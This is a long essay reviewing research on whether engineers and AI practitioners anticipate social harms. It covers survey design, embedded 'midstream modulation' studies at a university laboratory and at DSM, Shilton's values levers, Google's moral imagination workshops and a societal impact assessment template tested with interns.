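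In a hypothetical survey with two boxes, such as one for committed leaders and one for bias testing, 25% of respondents tick both, 45% tick neither, 15% tick only the first and 15% tick only the second. The odds ratio is (0.25 × 0.45) / (0.15 × 0.15), or 5. That is higher than any odds ratio Smith and colleagues found for leadership commitment, even though leaders have no effect on anyone in this example.

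Answering style can't fully explain the real results, because on its own it would give every pair of boxes a similar odds ratio. In the survey, incentives had no association with two of the practices, and the other odds ratios varied widely. But answering style is a reason to discount the smaller odds ratios. The survey was anonymous, so respondents had less reason to flatter their employer, though they might still have wanted to think well of themselves.

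A ticked box also gives little information about what someone did. "Conduct audits" could mean a month of testing by specialists or an afternoon of trying prompts. Smith and colleagues remark that a product manager considering data privacy might have an AI tool summarise the terms of service. They acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and did not observe anyone at work. Their list of practices also did not include delaying, changing or cancelling a product, so the survey can't show whether better anticipation affects what companies build.

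Researchers could remove some of these problems by randomly splitting each team, asking half its members about culture and the other half about practices, and comparing team averages. One person's answering style could then no longer create the association, although the analysis would have to allow for teammates giving similar answers. To find out whether culture or practices changed first, researchers would also have to measure culture before the practices changed. Kaptein's scale may be suitable for this. In a study of 368 managers cited by Huhtala and colleagues, the structure of the 58-item version stayed the same over two years, so a change in scores is less likely to come from people reading the questions differently.

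### Concern among people who build AI

Surveys can also test whether technical staff worry too little about the effects of technology, a common assumption behind efforts to change culture. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares answers given in 2025 by 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public.

| View | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% |
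| AI's long-term effect will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| AI's long-term effect will be positive | 33% | 10% |
| AI brings no overall benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |
| Companies should be free to train on public data without explicit consent | 31% | 4% |

Practitioners were more optimistic than the public, but nearly half thought their field's present effect was negative. There were only 76 practitioners, and they were not a random sample. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 57% for that share.

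Loakman and Lin didn't survey a random sample. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and looked for members of the public on Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Their practitioners included 69 academics and only 33 people from industry, before they removed those who rated their own knowledge of AI as low. Most respondents lived in Europe. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 1,000 Americans who had published on AI, and 56% expected it to have a positive long-term effect, compared with 33% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners. The level of concern inside large technology companies could therefore be well below 46%.

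Even so, many people in this sample kept working on a technology whose effects they judged bad. Loakman and Lin suggest that some stay in order to steer AI towards better uses. Others may think their own project is an exception. Someone who builds translation software can believe AI is damaging public debate and still see nothing wrong with their own product. Some may expect that someone else would do the same work if they left. Pay could also matter. Loakman and Lin mention well-paid jobs as a possible conflict of interest when practitioners judge whether companies need consent for training data. People whose concern outweighed these reasons may already have left the field and so be missing from the sample.

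If concern is this common, a workshop that only persuades engineers that technology can do harm will tell many of them what they already believe. Showing them that their colleagues believe it too might do more good. Suppose 46% of engineers were concerned and companies assigned them to teams at random. A concerned engineer on a team of ten would then have a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.54⁹) of having at least one concerned colleague. If she thought she was the only one on her team, she would almost always be mistaken, and an anonymous poll could correct the mistake. But Loakman and Lin didn't ask respondents what they thought their colleagues believed, so their survey can't show how often engineers make it.

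Worrying about AI in general is also different from anticipating specific harms. A researcher can worry about AI-generated misinformation, the area that respondents viewed most negatively, without asking whether the age-estimation model fails people with tremors. None of the published questions covered what practitioners had done about a possible harm in their own work.

### Comparing surveys from different years

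Researchers sometimes look for a change in attitudes by comparing a new survey with an older one. In 2024 Oldfield compared practitioners' answers with those from a survey that Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published in 2019. Such a comparison can suggest that practice has improved or stood still, but it can't prove a trend, because different people answered each time. AI work also spread to many more companies and occupations between 2019 and 2024, so a typical practitioner in 2024 may have had a different job from one in 2019.

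A change in the sample can look like a change in practice. In an invented example, 60% of responsible AI specialists and 20% of other developers say in each of two surveys that their team tests for fairness. Specialists make up a quarter of the earlier sample and three-quarters of the later one, so the overall figure rises from 30% to 50% although neither group has changed. A fall in the share of specialists could similarly hide a real improvement.

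Interviewing the same people twice, as Vaast did with some AI developers, avoids this problem. Survey researchers who can't find their earlier respondents can instead repeat the original questions word for word, recruit in the same way and weight both samples to the same mix of jobs. In the example, giving specialists and other developers equal weight would produce 40% in both years. Weighting works only if both surveys recorded people's jobs, and it can't correct for differences that neither survey measured, such as whether the volunteers in one year cared more about fairness than those in the other.

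## Embedded research in laboratories and companies

An embedded researcher is a social scientist or humanities scholar who works inside a technical team for weeks or longer. Embedded researchers can watch engineers make decisions instead of asking about them later. Many also try to influence the team, so their studies can help show whether anyone can deliberately change what engineers consider. But the same person often runs the intervention, collects the data and judges whether it worked.

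### From one laboratory to an international programme

Erik Fisher spent three years observing and interviewing engineers at a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado in Boulder before he tried to influence their work. In spring 2006 he began regularly discussing their decisions with them as they made them. *From Affect to Action* (Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein, 2020) reports that the engineers, who were making carbon nanotubes, became more aware of the environmental and social aspects of their work and switched to a less harmful catalyst. One of them said that without these discussions his project "could have been a whole different thing".

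Fisher and his colleagues called this approach midstream modulation. Governments usually try to steer technology upstream, by deciding what research to fund, or downstream, by regulating its use. The midstream is the research and development in between, and modulation means adjusting that work in small ways without changing its overall direction.

The Colorado study became the model for the Socio-Technical Integration Research programme, or STIR. The programme's seminar page, STIR (2022), reported more than 80 studies worldwide, and Pickering and Fisher (2026), in *Broadening Participation in STEM*, reported about 95 besides their own. Google's workshops resemble this method. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), which covers 70 moral imagination workshops, remarks that the literature on such methods shows they can succeed but offers less analysis of why.

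STIR researchers don't present themselves as advocates. Poznic and Fisher (2021), in *The Integrative Expert*, write that STIR's immediate goal is to assess whether technical experts can respond to social concerns, and that the experts choose any changes without encouragement from the researcher. In practice, researchers have found it hard to keep to this role.

### The four questions

A typical STIR study lasts about 12 weeks. The embedded researcher meets each participant regularly, often weekly, and asks about a decision the participant is facing. They divide the decision into four components: the opportunity, the considerations, the alternatives and the outcomes. In the version that Pickering and Fisher describe, the researcher writes the answers on a diagram with four quadrants and begins the next meeting by asking what has happened since.

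Suppose an engineer has to decide how an app for hiring plumbers and electricians should rank them in search results. Her draft formula scores each tradesperson as 0.7 × customer rating + 0.3 × recent activity. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and recent activity depends on the jobs completed in the past 90 days. Poznic and Fisher give one question for each component and match it to one of the four parts of responsible innovation. The engineer's answers are invented.

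| Component | Question | Part of responsible innovation | The engineer's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | What are you doing? | Reflexivity | Choosing a formula for search results |
| Considerations | Why are you doing it? | Inclusion | Active tradespeople reply faster, and the team has a bookings target |
| Alternatives | How could you do it? | Responsiveness | Ignore recent activity, count a longer period, or leave out time off |
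| Outcomes | Who might care? | Anticipation | Customers, the sales team, and tradespeople returning from leave |

Embedded research matches inclusion only loosely. Asking the engineer for her reasons may bring more points of view to mind, but only she and the researcher are in the room. An outsider, such as a plumber, might tell them about a problem that neither has thought of.

### A ranking decision in three stages

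STIR researchers look for three stages in what participants say and do. The first is de facto modulation, in which social considerations already affect a decision but nobody pays attention to them. In the second week, the engineer explains that she included recent activity because it predicts bookings. The company's sales target and the team's idea of a reliable worker have both influenced the formula, but nobody has discussed either.

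Reflexive modulation begins when a participant becomes aware of these influences. In the fifth week, the researcher asks who might care about the ranking, and the engineer thinks of a plumber returning from four months of parental leave. Before her leave, the plumber had a rating of 0.95 and recent activity of 0.9, so her score was 0.935. Now her activity is 0 and her score is 0.665. A busy competitor with a rating of 0.80 scores 0.83 and appears above her. Few customers will see the plumber, so her activity will recover slowly. The engineer realises that her formula treats parental leave as a sign of unreliability.

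Deliberate modulation is a change in practice that follows from this awareness. In the eighth week, the engineer changes the code to skip registered leave when counting back 90 days. The plumber's activity returns to 0.9 and her score to 0.935.

Smolka and colleagues note that a participant can go through all three stages in a few moments or over a whole study. An engineer can also stop partway. If the product manager rejects the leave rule because it might reduce bookings, the engineer will have anticipated the harm without changing the ranking. Researchers also use "deliberate modulation" broadly and might apply it if the engineer changed only how she argued for the rule, so a report of deliberate modulation doesn't necessarily mean that a product changed.

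### Five researchers at DSM

Most early studies took place in universities. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tested the method at DSM, a life-sciences and materials company with more than 22,000 employees. DSM assigned them five researchers from a single project in Delft, in the Netherlands. The project aimed to use a genetically modified microorganism and renewable resources to produce a substance that manufacturers were making from petrochemicals. All five researchers took part voluntarily.

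Steven Flipse was the embedded researcher. Between October 2009 and early 2010 he held ten roughly weekly interviews with each participant, plus one before and one after. The interviews produced about 60 hours of recordings, of which he and his colleagues transcribed about 20, choosing the passages on decisions and on social or ethical matters. Flipse also visited the laboratories and attended weekly meetings, but the published analysis doesn't use what he saw there. The study therefore relies mainly on what participants told him, as an ordinary interview study would.

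In university laboratories, researchers using the protocol had discussed each component of a decision from a technical and a social perspective. Flipse and colleagues added an economic perspective, because a company's researchers also have to consider its business. With this version, the engineer in the ranking example would ask how a leave rule affects bookings as well as plumbers.

Unlike earlier studies of this kind, the paper gives results for each participant.

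| Participant's role | First interview | Last interview | Main deliberate change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Could recall no ethical or social issues from the past year | Named objections to genetic modification, and sustainability | Used commercial and environmental arguments for speaking at a conference |
| Computer modelling | Said the project leader had the final say on research proposals | Thought the team set the direction together | Looked for better arguments for a research method |
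| Fermentation | Wasn't sure whether sustainability was a goal | Said it was | Organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating results, including sustainability |
| Purification | Already named a "green" product as a goal | Added waste and carbon emissions | Planned to collect information, including on sustainability, to argue for a machine |
| Quality control | Could think of no ethical, social or legal aspects | Named the environmental comparison with existing production | Concluded that an outside body should check the sustainability calculations, which DSM already arranged |

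In the published accounts, the participants changed how they argued and communicated. None completed a change to the organism, the production process or the equipment. The purification researcher came closest, but he was still planning to gather evidence for the machine he wanted. Flipse and colleagues published one participant's story in detail and only summarised the other four, so they may have left out smaller technical changes.

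DSM's business department had stopped the geneticist from presenting a poster about the project because it thought this would reveal too much too early. He wanted recognition and advice from other scientists. After talking through the company's reasons with Flipse, he decided to lobby for permission to speak the following year. By the last interview he had permission, and he explained that DSM needed to convince the market that its process was greener than a rival one.

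Flipse and colleagues present this as a deliberate modulation, but Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader. The new argument, Flipse's conversation or a shift in DSM's commercial plans could each explain the permission. It's also hard to say whom the change protected from harm. Like Wong's interviewee Britney, the geneticist had learned to present his wish in terms management would accept, but Britney was speaking for a product's users.

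Four of the five participants mentioned sustainability or ecological effects in their last interview. The project had set out to make a greener product, so they had mostly become more aware of an advantage that DSM already wanted to advertise. Of the published answers, only the geneticist's remark about objections to genetic modification might count against the project. Flipse and colleagues see the overlap with the company's reputation as a reason for businesses to adopt the method, but add that the method must leave room for critical inquiry to be "more than a public relations tool".

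The study offers some evidence on role definition. At the start, four of the five participants saw the interviews as something extra, but by the end, according to Flipse and colleagues, all five saw them as part of their work. Lange and colleagues hope for a similar shift among Google's engineers. But the participants were asked about an hour a week with a researcher they seem to have liked. The geneticist said it had been "a lot of fun", and the quality controller said it could be part of his job but wouldn't be for everybody. Neither answer shows that they had accepted responsibility for finding harms.

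### What the DSM study can't establish

Flipse asked about social and ethical aspects at the start, discussed them with participants for ten weeks and then asked about them again. Participants would be expected to have more to say the second time, and they may also have learned which answers he hoped to hear. Flipse and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that participants also acted differently, for instance by organising the symposium, and that participants checked the interpretation. The symposium is good evidence that one person did something new, but the participants' approval of the interpretation is weaker evidence.

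The study had no control group, and even a small one could have helped. Suppose DSM had offered ten similar researchers and Flipse had chosen five at random to interview. If all five became more aware, and so did one of the other five, six people would have improved. Only 5 of the 210 ways to choose six people from ten include all five interviewees, so chance alone would produce this result about 2% of the time. If two of the others had improved instead of one, the figure would be 10 in 120, or about 8%. The two groups would need to work on separate projects, because colleagues talk to one another, and someone who didn't know which interviews came first should judge the answers.

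It is also unclear whether the effects lasted. Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that participants might return to their old habits once the meetings end. Researchers could return a year later to examine the project's records and see whether newcomers had picked up the new habits. DSM's project managers thought the study had been valuable for individuals but had hoped for a broader benefit to the company.

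The Colorado engineers did complete a technical change, possibly because they had more control. Flipse and colleagues point out that researchers in industry design experiments and interpret results but mostly don't carry out the laboratory work. The geneticist at DSM wasn't even free to decide whether to show a poster. If this explains the difference, similar conversations may raise awareness in both places but affect technical choices mainly where participants have the authority to make them. This is only a guess, because the comparison is between one laboratory and one company project.

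### Values levers in a phone-sensing laboratory

The Center for Embedded Networked Sensing, a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, hired Katie Shilton to help a team of about thirty students, staff and faculty deal with privacy. The laboratory developed software for collecting data through mobile phones, including an application that recorded a person's location every thirty seconds to estimate their carbon footprint and exposure to air pollution. *Technology Development with an Agenda* (Shilton, 2010) describes how she spent at least ten hours a week there, joined design meetings, drafted privacy policies, wrote papers with the engineers and interviewed 27 of them.

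Shilton noticed that some ordinary activities led the engineers to talk about values, and she later called these activities values levers. *That's Not An Architecture Problem!* (Shilton, 2015) defines them as work practices that open ethical discussions during design and encourage people to treat ethics as important to the work.

One lever was for developers to test the software on themselves. A student who let a colleague track their location for a week or two felt watched, and thought they ought to go out more. The student trusted the laboratory but would have been "kind of scared" if a company had owned the data. Another developer had shown little interest in privacy before trying a health application. After looking through its questions, they wrote to the team that they now understood how critical privacy was. Both had treated the data as something for their programs to process, but testing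 the software made them see it as information about their own lives.

Working with other disciplines was a second lever. When Shilton asked the computer science students who was in charge of a project's data, they often answered vaguely because they concentrated on building systems. Statisticians attended the weekly meetings and kept asking about the data, which led to discussions of how to represent, share and protect it. The engineers saw the statisticians as colleagues, but considered the needs of outside clients separate from their own.

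Funding also affected these discussions. Well-funded projects had larger and more varied teams, with regular meetings that laboratory leaders often attended. Projects with two or three developers relied on emails and informal conversations, and fewer ethical concerns came up. This complicates the view that small, autonomous teams are the best place to start, since such teams may have nobody who would ask an unexpected question.

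Other influences did less than Shilton had expected. Most students denied that their advisers' values had affected them, although she had seen advisers redirect projects. The university's institutional review board made students think about consent, but many treated its forms as paperwork and passed them to an administrator. One student lost respect for the board after it approved what the student considered the laboratory's most invasive project and objected only to how the team stored a form. A hard control can make people take ethics less seriously if they think the reviewers don't understand the technology.

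Shilton reports a clearer link to what the laboratory built than the DSM study does. In the laboratory's early systems, phones sent data straight to the servers of whoever ran the application. Because of concerns about privacy and participation, the engineers began building a Personal Data Vault, where users could store and examine their data before deciding what to share. The vault was still under development when Shilton wrote about it in 2010.

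Her account can't show how much of this she caused. The laboratory's leaders already cared about privacy, and she thought their support was essential. The centre had also started requiring students to prepare consent forms, and to consider letting users check and delete their data, before borrowing phones for a study. Incentives may also have helped. One student had found privacy dull until they saw it as a user's control over data, which seemed new and exciting. A university laboratory rewards new ideas, so its students could build the vault while advancing their careers. An engineer at a company that rewards launches might find the same idea just as interesting but have no time for it.

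### Why the levers were harder to use in a second project

Shilton then studied Named Data Networking, a project at ten American universities to redesign the basic architecture of the internet. From 2011 to 2014 she attended in-person gatherings and dozens of remote meetings, and she interviewed 13 project members.

Some of the same levers worked. When staff installed webcams in their own office that ran on the new network, they realised that the network could threaten their privacy because it stored copies of data on many servers. A legal scholar's presentation on government wiretapping led the team to debate whether its design should support such surveillance. Shilton also identified a new lever, imagining particular uses of the network. For example, thinking about cars that exchange data over a limited connection led the engineers to discuss fairness, because they had to decide whose data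 should go first.

But the engineers talked about social effects less often than those at the phone laboratory had. Shilton suggests that they had fewer chances to build trust, because they worked at different universities and spent their in-person meetings on formal presentations. They also found it hard to picture the people their technology would affect, since anyone might use the internet for almost anything. When they discussed adding a standard time stamp to every packet of data, they saw that it would improve security but would also require every machine to have access to standard time. It was hard to decide which mattered more without knowing how people would use the network. Developers of general-purpose AI models also have difficulty predicting how people will use their technology and whom it will affect.

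In both projects, Shilton counted a lever as successful if it started a conversation about values or the ethical implications of a design. This measure is evidence of whether the engineers anticipated ethical issues, but not necessarily of what they built.

### Few studies inside software and AI companies

Shilton studied software engineers at universities rather than companies. Little embedded research has been published on how software and AI companies deal with social effects. Deng and colleagues found few studies that used direct observation, but their review was about responsible AI and doesn't cover every corporate ethnography.

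One of the exceptions is *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), in which Samir Passi and Solon Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They followed how the team turned a broad business goal into something a model could predict. The team kept renegotiating the problem, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. In the ranking example, this is when someone decides that "a good plumber" means one whom customers are likely to book. By the time anyone tested the finished model for fairness, it would be too late to question that choice. An interviewer who asked about ethics might never hear of it, because the team wouldn't think of it as an ethical decision.

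STIR has been used in work close to software engineering, though with students. Pickering and Fisher report on three computing students at an American community college who had a paid internship bringing internet access to poorer households in Phoenix, Arizona. One was writing instructions for setting up the equipment. In his third recorded conversation, he realised that parents might have to help and that many didn't read English well. He suggested a Spanish translation and offered to work on it, and the project team agreed with the idea. The paper doesn't say whether families ever received the translation.

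The transcripts also show how much the embedded researcher can contribute. When the student recommended pointing the device towards the nearest school, Pickering asked about families with children at two different schools. In other conversations she asked "Anything else?" until a student raised a social consideration. Flipse and colleagues say the embedded researcher should avoid supplying suggestions. Pickering also had 35 years of industry experience and had offered the students mentoring, so they had good reason to follow her lead. A good mentor could have produced some of the same results without the STIR protocol.

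Some of the programme's other studies took place in industry, but it is unclear whether any involved software engineers at a large technology company. Whether the evidence for midstream modulation applies to such companies therefore depends on how similar their engineers are to biotechnologists, nanotechnology researchers and students. Software teams can change a product much faster than a chemical company can, which might make conversations more effective. But a 12-week study could span several product releases and a reorganisation.

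### Access, confidentiality and publication

An embedded researcher needs the company's permission throughout the study, whereas an interviewer can meet an employee outside work. Flipse and colleagues suggested to DSM beforehand that the method could encourage creative thinking, and they suspect that managers took this as a promise. In their experience, companies take part when they expect a benefit. Firms that agree are therefore likely to be more open than average, and they may choose projects in which they have little to hide. DSM offered a project with an environmental aim.

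Time is another obstacle. In *Responsible innovation during front-end development*, Flipse and van de Loo (2018) worried that businesses would find 12 weeks too long, so they tried a shorter version with three project leaders in engineering and construction for the Dutch process industry. Each leader had five meetings, three of which used the decision protocol. To save time, van de Loo, who had a technical background, prepared with a list of 47 things that can complicate a project, including political influences and outside stakeholders. Flipse and van de Loo concluded that the method broadened and deepened the leaders' deliberations. However, they also say that outsiders are useful partly because they don't know the organisation's rules and so break them. Someone who arrives with the industry's own list of problems may be less likely to ask why the project exists.

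Companies usually require embedded researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement at DSM protected technical details and participants' identities, and kept the full description of the project secret. This was reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the conversations affected the technology. The same problem would arise if a search company let a researcher publish what engineers said about a ranking formula but not the formula itself. A company could let an independent auditor compare the versions of the technology from before and after the study, and publish only whether they differed in the way the researcher reports.

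Researchers also need to agree in advance who can stop them from publishing. It's sensible to let participants correct quotations, as Flipse and colleagues did, and to let a company remove trade secrets. If the company can also block conclusions, the published studies will make the intervention look more successful than it was. Suppose 20 companies host researchers and the intervention works in ten. If all ten successes are published but companies block seven of the ten failures, readers will see ten successes in 13 studies, or 77%, although the true rate is 50%. Researchers could reduce this problem by registering each study publicly before it starts, so that others can at least count those that are never published.

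### Adversary or captive

An embedded researcher may lose the team's cooperation by criticising too much, or stop criticising by trying too hard to be useful. Smolka and colleagues call these the dangers of becoming an adversarial outsider or a co-opted insider. When Fisher presented his plans to the Colorado laboratory, a senior researcher asked how he could be sure that he wasn't proposing "midstream manipulation". Fisher tensed up and began preparing a defence. Then he noticed that the engineers were trying not to laugh, and he laughed with them. He came to think that they were as nervous about the study as he was.

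Smolka and colleagues argue that researchers should pay attention to such moments of discomfort, because they often reveal that two groups take different things for granted. They say researchers can acknowledge the difference, as Fisher did, emphasise it or play it down.

In 2018 Mareike Smolka joined a neuroscience team in Caen, France, that was studying the effects of meditation. Participants in a brain scanner watched silent videos of people suffering, and the most emotional clips seemed to show mainly disabled people and scenes from African and Arab countries. When Smolka objected, a doctoral student replied that an ethics committee had approved the task and that most participants hadn't remarked on it. The students took ethics to mean looking after the people in the study. Deng and colleagues found the same assumption among industry researchers. Smolka kept raising the matter until the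 neuroscientists began to discuss the clips as a possible source of bias. They suggested adding other clips and planned to take the bias into account in their analysis.

Smolka at first worried that an ethical objection had become a technical question about measurement. She later decided the two were connected, because one of the students had come to see the search for better methods as an ethical discussion. A sceptic could reply that the scientists had accepted only the part of her criticism that fitted their existing standards. Smolka and colleagues don't report that the team changed the videos, so it's hard to tell who is right.

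Alexandra Hausstein played down her differences from the scientists she worked with, who were developing three-dimensional manufacturing at the molecular scale. They said they did basic research and weren't responsible for its applications. She stopped pressing them about wider effects, avoided academic jargon and changed how she dressed. The scientists came to trust her, and Smolka and colleagues count the resulting give-and-take as a deliberate modulation. But she gained that trust partly by dropping the question most important to a study of social effects. The scientists also often asked her whether their answers were "correct", which supports the suspicion that participants in such studies try to please the researcher.

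These accounts give useful advice on how to speak up and remain welcome. They are less useful to a researcher whose host can end the study or withhold a future contract, because all three researchers worked with publicly funded or university science. Flipse and colleagues acknowledge this pressure and warn that criticism beyond what a company tolerates can damage relations with its managers.

Shilton noticed the pull towards captivity in her own behaviour. Although she wanted the phone laboratory to collect as little data as possible, she once suggested that a health project track people's location continuously instead of letting them choose when to record it. She thought such compromises had some value because they showed the engineers that she wasn't rigid. To keep the compromises from going too far, she recommends that embedded researchers report to outside supervisors who share their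 core values, stay in touch with like-minded colleagues and perhaps work for fixed terms. Her own dissertation committee had helped her in this way. A fixed term needn't prevent trust from developing, since she began to have influence after a month or two and Flipse and colleagues found 12 weeks sufficient. Outside supervisors would help most if they, rather than the host company, also controlled the researcher's pay and next job.

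## Trials of workshops and impact assessments

A 12-week embedded study is a large commitment for a company. Workshops and assessment templates take between about an hour and a week, so a company could offer them to hundreds of teams. It could also test them fairly easily by giving them to some teams before others. Hardly anyone has published such a comparison from inside a technology company, and most of the evidence comes from participants' opinions and short tasks.

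Evidence from these trials is easy to misread because one outcome does not guarantee another. Participants may enjoy an exercise, think of harms they had missed, change a decision, or still be working differently a year later.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

Lange and colleagues built their workshops on moral imagination, the ability to see the limits of one's view of a decision and to imagine other views and options. They took the idea from the business ethicist Patricia Werhane. Facilitators lead a team through four steps (reflection, expansion, evaluation and action) and adapt the exercises to the team's product. Ben Zevenbergen, who helped set up the programme, described it in *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025), a talk at Berkeley Lab. A workshop typically took a week, and the facilitators spent 8 to 12 hours of it with the team.

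Suppose a team is building an app that listens to phone calls and then writes the user a short summary. In the reflection step, the facilitators ask the engineers why they work on this product rather than another. One says that his father is losing his hearing and misses what doctors tell him on the phone. Another hates taking notes. The facilitators write down what they hear, explain what an ethical value is, and ask the engineers to label the values in their own words. Zevenbergen said teams typically found 40 to 60 values, then spent up to an hour choosing the four or five that should guide their work. The call-summary team chooses independence, accuracy, convenience, privacy and trust.

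The facilitators drew graphs to show that people often mean different things by the same word. For privacy, one axis ran from the right to be left alone to the right to control information, and the other from an individual right to a social good. Two engineers who both want privacy may point to opposite corners of this graph. One would never process the words of the other person on a call, while the second would process them and let that person see the result.

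In this step everyone hears what their colleagues care about, which could correct the kind of mistake that kept seven of ten people silent in the earlier example. But it isn't anonymous, so an engineer who fears her manager can still leave out her doubts.

In the expansion step, facilitators challenge the team's views, mainly with a technomoral scenario, a story that extends the team's technology 5 or 10 years into the future and stops at a cliffhanger. Science-fiction writers who worked at Google helped write these scenarios. In one for the invented team, apps summarise almost every phone call. A man claims that his late mother promised him her flat over the phone, and his app's summary supports his claim. His sister, who was also on the call, says their mother was joking. Nobody kept a recording, and the story ends as a judge asks to see the summary.

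The engineers then argue the case in small groups, usually in roles that make them uncomfortable. The engineer keenest to launch has to speak for the sister. Zevenbergen explained that this keeps people from repeating what they would have said anyway. Playing a role may also make criticism safer, as the card game did for some of the players Widder and colleagues studied. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes the scenario as a way to have developers examine their intentions and justify their choices.

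Participants also imagine living in a world with the product, without knowing which of the affected people they will be. They use a list of types of harm to find their own examples. By the end, Zevenbergen said, a team with four or five values had probably found about 20 conflicts between those values. Five values make only ten pairs, so some pairs must conflict in more than one way. On the call-summary team, accuracy conflicts with privacy both because a good summary needs the sister's words and because engineers can check a summary only by listening to the call.

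In the evaluation step, the team uses moral theories, which the facilitators briefly introduce, to reason about these conflicts. Lange and colleagues think engineers mostly weigh outcomes. By that standard the app looks good, because it saves millions of people a few minutes a day and seriously harms very few. An argument from rights could lead to a different answer, because the sister never agreed to let a machine write the lasting account of her family's conversation, and saving other people time doesn't change that.

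Zevenbergen gave a real example of how a graph can help at this stage. A Google image generator had produced a racially diverse group when someone asked for a picture of the founding fathers of the United States. In a discussion afterwards, participants plotted diversity against historical accuracy, pointed to possible compromises and worked out what each would mean technically. As he remembered it, they ended up near the middle, giving accuracy more weight for requests about history.

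He also said that somebody had turned up the diversity setting after the product's reviews. An early workshop couldn't have examined that change either. It could have helped only by getting the team into the habit of questioning late changes, and nobody has measured whether the workshops do this.

### From a concern to a product requirement

In the action step, participants choose a few concerns to pursue, and facilitators help them turn these into responsibility objectives. An objective can go into the product requirements document, which sets out what engineers must build, or into the objectives and key results that a person or team uses as performance goals.

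| Stage | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Concern from the scenario | The sister didn't know that an app was writing an account of her words |
| Responsibility objective | People who haven't chosen call summaries know about them and can refuse |
| Product requirement | The app plays a spoken notice before it starts, and any caller can stop it by pressing a key |
| Team goal for the quarter | In a test with 200 callers, at least 90% can say afterwards that the app was summarising the call |

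The numerical goal matters because a team could meet the product requirement with a quick, mumbled notice. If only 150 of the 200 callers (75%) remember it, the team has missed its goal and has to improve the notice.

Even so, another goal may override this one. Suppose a clear notice leads 8% of users to turn summaries off, and the product manager's own target is the number of people using them. The workshop method doesn't settle which target takes priority. Lange and colleagues expect a team to treat an objective as legitimate if its members negotiated it together, but the product manager's boss may not have taken part.

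Some teams wanted a different sort of help, which Zevenbergen called "ammunition to say no". A vice-president might have asked a team to explore an idea that its members thought was unethical. The team then spent a week with the facilitators working out how to justify a refusal. These teams had already anticipated the harm and needed a way to act on it. Zevenbergen didn't say how often vice-presidents accepted the refusals, but if they often did, that would be good evidence that shared norms can give engineers some power over their managers.

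### The workshops' record

In their 2023 preprint, Lange and colleagues report more than 50 workshops over two years, but elsewhere in the paper they report more than 40. The abstract of the later journal version gives the number as more than 60, and by 2025 the total had passed 70.

The growing numbers show that teams kept taking part, but they don't measure whether the workshops worked. The favourable assessments are the impressions of people who ran the programme. Lange and colleagues call the early results encouraging and say that, in their experience, participants come to see the value of finding out how their product will work in society. Zevenbergen said that many teams adopted their own ethical criteria for choosing between designs, and that the workshops let people raise objections and have the team consider them.

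In 2023 the programme had a separate line of research on whether the method changes a team's culture. Its members have since published more on the scenarios and on why engineers might trust the facilitators, but they don't seem to have published any measured effect on teams or products. It is also unclear whether Google still runs the workshops. Zevenbergen gave his talk in September 2025 as he was leaving the company to start his own venture.

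Google could have tested the workshops by putting interested teams on a waiting list and choosing at random which went first. But with only 70 teams, 35 in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations. If the workshops improved culture by 0.3 standard deviations, the figure assumed in an earlier example, the trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant effect.

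### A template designed with researchers

In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025), which also reported the interviews with 25 industry researchers, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan present a Societal Impact Assessment template. They wanted a tool that researchers could use without waiting for deeper changes in the industry.

The template began as a draft based on existing assessments, including Microsoft's for AI products and others from the Canadian government and Britain's National Health Service. Each of the 25 researchers went through successive drafts with one of their own papers in mind and suggested changes. Sixteen people with experience of impact assessments or responsible computing also suggested changes, 14 in half-hour sessions and two in written comments. The published template is the seventh version.

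The sessions revealed problems that a designer working alone might have missed. Researchers kept switching between sections, for example between a group of people and a way of misusing the research, so Deng and colleagues left the parts on impact unnumbered. One expert had noticed that researchers tend to "stay in their comfort zone" and repeat familiar points about harm. Another had seen many assessments that named a harm but proposed no way to address it.

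The final version has 16 questions in four sections:

- Project background covers what the research is, in language that product and compliance teams can follow, and what the researchers plan to release and to whom.
- Intended uses covers possible applications, especially in the company's own products.
- Potential impact covers the people affected, the best outcome for them, and possible harms.
- Planning for mitigation covers how serious each harm is and what to do about it.

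An introductory video explains that the template isn't about protecting study participants, a common misunderstanding in the interviews.

Under potential impact, researchers consider accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and harm from using the technology as intended. Accidental misuse of the call-summary app might involve a receptionist trusting a summary that got a patient's dose wrong. A man could abuse the app by monitoring his wife's calls. Even if everyone used it as intended, people might stop discussing sensitive matters by phone.

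In the mitigation section, researchers judge how likely and severe each harm is, how many people it would affect, and how soon it might happen. They then decide what to do about the most serious ones. If they can't make a change themselves, they write down how they will encourage someone else to make it. This gives researchers something to do about a harm even when, like many of those interviewed, they believe addressing it is the product team's responsibility.

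### One week with 15 interns

Deng and colleagues tried the template with 15 research interns, mainly doctoral students, at one large American technology company. Full-time researchers had been reluctant to give up the time, and some feared that rivals would learn of their unpublished work. Each intern had a week to complete the template for a current project, then filled in a survey and gave an interview. They spent between 25 and 150 minutes on the template, with an average of 81, and their answers ranged from 147 to 1,312 words. Eleven went back to it at least once.

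| Statement in the survey | Interns who agreed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| I would recommend the template to other computing researchers | 15 |
| It could help me draft an impact statement for my paper | 14 |
| It convinced me, or further convinced me, to consider possible harms | 12 |
| It adds value to the research process | 11 |
| I would use it again | 7 |

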